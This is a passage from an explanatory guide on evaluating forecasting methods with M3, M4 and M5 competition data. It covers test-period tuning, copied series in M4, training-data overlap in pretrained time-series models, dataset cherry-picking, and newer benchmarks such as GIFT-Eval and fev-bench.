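Fildes pointed out that no known statistics of a series would tell a practitioner whether to use a combination, Smyl's method or something simpler. He recommended that each organisation run its own competition on its own data and use results like M4's only to decide which methods to include. For a retailer, a sensible shortlist would be Seasonal Naive, ES_bu, a combination of statistical methods and a global LightGBM model that uses the retailer's promotion data. The retailer should test them over several periods, because the order of the leading methods can change from month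 to month. If it keeps stock records, it can also leave out days when the shelf was empty, which is not possible with the M5 data.

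## Testing new methods on competition data that are already public

The test periods of M3, M4 and M5 have been public for years, so researchers who test a new method on them can't keep the outcomes hidden until scoring, as a company running its own contest can with its latest sales. Smyl and Im had to commit to their forecasts before they knew the outcomes. A method built since then may have a lower error because it forecasts better, or because its developers knew the outcomes or its training data included them.

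The M5 entries give an idea of how much it helps to know the test data. If the teams could have chosen among their own submissions after the results were known, 62% more of them would have beaten the benchmark ES_bu without improving their methods.

Later researchers can also read the winners' solutions, as Ma and Fildes did before they built their LightGBM models. That was reasonable because they were studying why scores vary, but it would be unfair to treat the model that outscored Im's as if it had competed against it.

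### Tuning on the test period

Every forecasting method has settings, such as how much history it reads or how quickly it adapts to change. Researchers can choose them safely by holding back the last stretch of the training data as a validation period, comparing versions of the method on it, and scoring only the chosen version on the test period. Some researchers instead compare the versions on the test period itself and report the best one. This can happen without any intention to cheat, for example when someone gets a disappointing test score, changes a setting and tries again.

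Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good versions of a method on M5, and chance gives their test scores a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will on average score 0.019 better than a typical version. That advantage is more than twice the gap between first and second place in M5, and it would disappear in a new test period.

The same effect appears in real scores from Ma and Fildes' recursive and non-recursive models, which were almost equally accurate over five periods. A researcher who chose between them by their test-period scores would seem to have won M5.

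### Copied series in M4's daily data

A researcher who never looks at the test period can still benefit from information about it in the training data. The M4 series end at different dates, so the training data for one series may cover the days in another series' test period. If the two series move together, a method can use the first to forecast the second.

Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, showed how much this was worth on the 4,227 daily series. They had entered M4 as a class of 24 students and one instructor at the University of Tartu. Their method, the "correlator", worked as follows:

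1. Take the last 14 days of a series.
2. Compare them with every 14-day stretch, in any daily series, that has at least 14 more days after it.
3. If the best match has a correlation of at least 0.9999, take the 14 days that follow it.
4. Rescale those days to the level and spread of the first series, and use them as the forecast.

For example, if a series ends with 10, 12 and 11, and another contains 100, 120, 110, 130 and 140, the first three of those values match perfectly, and the next two, divided by ten, give a forecast of 13 and 14. Another rule rejected forecasts that varied much more than the recent data. Where the correlator found no match, the team used the median of five simpler models.

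| Forecasts for the daily series | OWA |
|---|---|
| Median of the five models only | 0.995 |
| Comb, the M4 benchmark | 0.979 |
| The team's actual entry | 0.930 |
| With the correlator as designed | 0.903 |
| With the correlator restricted to past data | 0.917 |
| With the best correlator settings, found afterwards | 0.848 |

The correlator found a match for only 518 series, but its error on them was 91% lower than Naive's. The actual entry did worse than the design because of two programming errors, one of which left out about half of the series.

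The last row shows the result of tuning on the test period. Ingel and colleagues relaxed the correlation threshold to 0.999 and dropped the rule about variation. They knew this helped only because the organisers had released the test data, and they openly presented the result as a retrospective analysis. A paper that reported only the 0.848 would seem to beat Comb by 13%.

The correlator used data from the future in only 26% of cases, and it kept most of its gain without them. Much of that remaining gain probably came from faults in the data. When the team compared whole series instead of 14-day stretches, they found 1,004 series, almost a quarter of the total, that ended with a close match to part of another series or to an earlier part of themselves. Some matches were about 4,000 days long. Two series with the same official start date matched only after the team shifted one of them, so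 the recorded dates may be wrong. Another series becomes a near-copy of a different one when cut into three pieces and rearranged.

A global model that learns from all the daily series could pick up such copies without its developer noticing. The effect on the overall M4 score is limited, because the correlator found matches for only 2.5% of the 100,000 series. But the leading entries are only about 2% apart, so even a small effect could change their ranking.

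Researchers can look for copies before training any models. The R package *tsdataleaks* (2024) searches a collection for them automatically. In the yearly series of the 1982 competition, it found seven matches. Three of them, two exact copies and one rescaled copy, would have helped an entrant.

In M5, a model is less likely to be trained on data from the test period because all the series end on the same day. This can still happen if a researcher adds outside data, such as another retailer's sales, that run past the start of the test period.

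### Models that trained on the benchmark

Pretrained forecasting models such as Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. If that collection included a benchmark, a model's scores on that benchmark don't show how the model handles unfamiliar data.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 time series foundation models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train or adapt any of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names (at least three for one electricity dataset) and in rescaled or resampled versions.

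The M competition series can easily end up in a model's training data. The Monash repository, a popular source for training, includes M3 and M4. According to *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, the collection used to train Moirai includes M5's sales data. Readers therefore need to check each model's list of training data, including which frequencies were used, before trusting its score on an M competition.

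Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of overlap between training and test data in *GIFT-Eval*. They compared an existing version of Moirai, whose training data included 0.1% of their test data, with a version trained on none of it. On the affected datasets, the existing version's MAPE was on average 8 percentage points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The advantage was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest, perhaps because larger models can memorise more.

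These averages are approximate because the table Meyer and colleagues compiled from the experiment lists the same six pairs of scores under two datasets. The two versions may also have differed in the rest of their training data.

A model can benefit from training data that cover the test period even if it never saw the test series, because events such as a financial crisis affect many series at once. Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indexes, and had it forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, during 2020. In one version the seven indexes stopped in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020, including the COVID-19 crash. Up to the start of May, the second version had an average error of 190 points, compared with 217 for the first, and was more accurate in eight of ten runs. After that the two were equally accurate.

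By the same logic, a model trained on share prices from 2008 could have an advantage on any M4 series with a test period in that year. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large this effect is in full-size pretrained models.

### The M3 rerun with deep learning

M3 had seemed to show that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones, and researchers kept reusing its data to check whether that was still true. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on the 1,045 M3 monthly series that had more than 80 observations. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon on both sMAPE and MASE. Critics objected that the study left out deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

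Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, therefore repeated the comparison with four kinds of deep network from Amazon's GluonTS software. They chose the settings using the end of the training data, not the test period. They then trained 50 networks of each kind on many series at once and took the median of all 200 forecasts. The main benchmark was the median of the forecasts from two statistical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

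| | 200 deep networks | Two statistical methods |
|---|---|---|
| sMAPE, 1,045 monthly series | 10.41 | 10.97 |
| MASE, 1,045 monthly series | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| sMAPE, all 3,003 series | 12.27 | 13.04 |
| sMAPE, all 3,003 series, two test periods | 12.60 | 13.50 |
| Computing time, 1,045 monthly series | 20,680 minutes | 78 minutes |

The networks' sMAPE was 5.9% lower than the statistical median's on the full M3 data, and the difference was significant in an MCB test. On the monthly series, their advantage was smaller on MASE (2.3%) than on sMAPE (5.1%). Their advantage also grew with the horizon. On the 1,045 monthly series, their error was 8.1% higher than the median's for the first month ahead and 8.4% lower for the 18th.

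Makridakis and colleagues suggested that this was because statistical methods normally minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks minimised it over the whole horizon. To test the idea, they fitted a simple exponential smoothing method both ways. The version fitted to all 18 months was worse at first and better later, as they expected.

The networks took more than 14 days to train and forecast, 265 times as long as the statistical methods. This excludes the 7,289 hours spent choosing the settings. About 75 networks would have given similar accuracy in roughly a third of the computing time.

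The size of the gain also depends on which method the networks are compared with. The same paper lists a newer statistical method, related to Theta, with an sMAPE of 12.71 on the full data, which reduces the networks' lead to 3.5%. M3 series also cover different periods, so a network trained on all of them may have seen later values of related series. Statistical methods fitted to each series separately can't benefit from this, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from it.

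Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues (2021), in *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, tried many ways of combining forecasts on about 16,000 series from M3, M4, M5 and a database of American economic statistics. Combining helped, but no method was clearly best. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) found that combining two or three models is often enough for near-optimal results.

### Choosing datasets that suit the method

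A researcher can avoid all these problems and still mislead readers by reporting only the datasets on which a method does well. To measure how misleading this can be, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods, seven classical and six based on neural networks, by sMAPE on a set of common benchmarks. Half of the 14 benchmarks they list come from the M competitions: the yearly, quarterly and monthly parts of M3 and M4, and M5's daily product sales.

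For each method, they then searched for the selection of datasets that made it look best. Papers that introduce new methods typically use three to six datasets.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% (10 of 13) |

Informer, a neural network for long series, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th on single datasets, but it could come first on a selection of up to five. Exponential smoothing (ETS) and the neural network NHITS had the best median ranks, and exponential smoothing was more consistent. Roque and colleagues estimate that the risk of wrongly naming a method the best is about 40% lower with six datasets than with three.

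These percentages describe what a selective researcher could do, not how often researchers do it. Using sMAPE probably also added to the instability, because M5's product sales contain many zeros. Each dataset counts equally, so an hourly benchmark with a single series has the same influence as M4's 48,000 monthly series. The experiment still shows that ranking first on four datasets is weak evidence, particularly if the paper doesn't explain why it used those four.

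Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) argue in *Forecasting with Deep Learning* that a single average sMAPE over a dataset hides the conditions under which another method would be better. They propose evaluating forecasts from several perspectives.

### Benchmark collections in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly compare pretrained models on large collections of datasets, in which the M competitions play a smaller part. GIFT-Eval, which Aksu and colleagues built at Salesforce, includes 99,974 series from M4, nearly the whole competition and 69% of the benchmark's series. But it averages results across 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, only six of which come from M4, so a model can do well overall despite doing badly on M4. The test data do not include M3 or M5.

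Aksu and colleagues also published a separate training collection of about 230 billion observations that does not overlap with the test data. A model trained only on this collection can be tested fairly on GIFT-Eval's M4 series, but probably not on M5, whose sales seem to be in the training collection. GIFT-Eval flags the results of models that trained on test data. *TS-Arena* (2025) objects that a flag doesn't make the scores comparable, because nobody knows how much the overlap improved them.

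*fev-bench* uses M5 but not M4. Three of its 100 tasks are to forecast the 30,490 product-store series by day, week and month, with price and calendar information. It scores the forecasts with MASE and with a scaled quantile loss similar to the measure in M5's Uncertainty competition. These scores don't account for dollar sales or for totals across products and stores, which decided the M5 rankings, so a model that does well on these tasks might not have done well in the competition.

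Developers who submit a model to *fev-bench* must declare which tasks overlap with its training data. The benchmark replaces the model's scores on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no declared overlap. Developers declared overlaps with 28 tasks for Moirai-2.0 and 10 for TimesFM-2.5.

The rule covers only data at the same frequency, so a developer who trained a model on M5's daily sales would not have to declare this for the weekly and monthly tasks. Meyer and colleagues argue that the daily, weekly and monthly versions should count as the same data, since a model could learn the trend from one and use it on another.

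The table gives some of the *fev-bench* results. A skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than Seasonal Naive's, using a geometric mean over the 100 tasks.

| Model | Type | Skill score, MASE | Skill score, quantile loss | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
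| TabPFN-TS | Pretrained | 29.8% | 41.5% | 109.4 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| Statistical ensemble | Median of four methods | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |

The statistical ensemble is the combination that finished sixth in M4, close behind the leaders. Chronos-2's MASE was about 23% lower than the ensemble's and 15% lower than that of CatBoost, a program similar to LightGBM. The benchmark also included LightGBM, Theta and exponential smoothing, but its summary omits them because it shows only the strongest models of each type.

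Statistical methods were faster in the M3 rerun, but most pretrained models now forecast in far less time than it takes to fit four statistical methods to each series. These times exclude the models' original training.

Leakage doesn't seem to explain the pretrained models' lead. Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS have no declared overlap between their training data and any task. When the *fev-bench* team dropped the 10 tasks with a declared overlap for at least one other model, and left out Moirai-2.0, the order of the remaining models did not change. In a newer ranking of 29 methods, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a general model for data tables, with no extra training on time series, placed sixth behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0.

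These results don't show by how much pretrained models would have beaten the M4 or M5 entrants. Most *fev-bench* tasks use other kinds of data, such as electricity demand and measurements from computer systems. Many tasks also supply extra information, such as prices or weather, which the statistical ensemble can't use.

Meyer and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which benchmarks use only data recorded after the latest training date of any model in the comparison, so that no model could have trained on them. The M3, M4 and M5 data can't meet these rules, because even M5 ends in June 2016. *TS-Arena*, by some of the same researchers, instead collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, as M6 did.

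*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing each model only on data from after its training ended. In its example, the MASE of Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash was about 15% higher on data from after June 2024 than on earlier data. The MASE of two pretrained forecasting models, whose training data could not have included either period, changed by less than 2%. The later data were therefore probably not much harder to forecast, and Gemini's training data may have included some of the earlier outcomes.

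*fev-bench* describes tests on future or hidden data as a complement to public benchmarks, not a replacement. Waiting for outcomes can take months, and if the test data stay hidden, developers can't see which series their model fails on.

### Questions to ask about a reported score

A paper that reports a score on M3, M4 or M5 should give enough detail to answer these questions:

- Which data did the authors use to choose the settings, and how many versions did they try? A good answer names a validation period that ends before the test period.
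- Did the model train on several series at once, and did any of them run past the start of another's test period? The M4 organisers have since published the starting dates, though some may be wrong.
- If the model was pretrained, which datasets did it train on, at which frequencies and up to what date? Training on the early part of a test series already means that the result isn't zero-shot.
- Is the score the official one, over all the series? MASE on M5's product sales can't be compared with Im's WRMSSE of 0.520.
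- Do the comparisons include a combination of statistical methods and, for sales data, LightGBM? The authors should have tuned these as carefully as their own method and given them the same prices and calendar data.
- Why did the authors choose these datasets, and on which ones did their method lose?
- Is the improvement larger than the differences between test periods, and between repeated runs of the same method?
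- Has anyone tested the method on data recorded after its developers finished it? A company can do this with its own unpublished sales from the months since the model's release.
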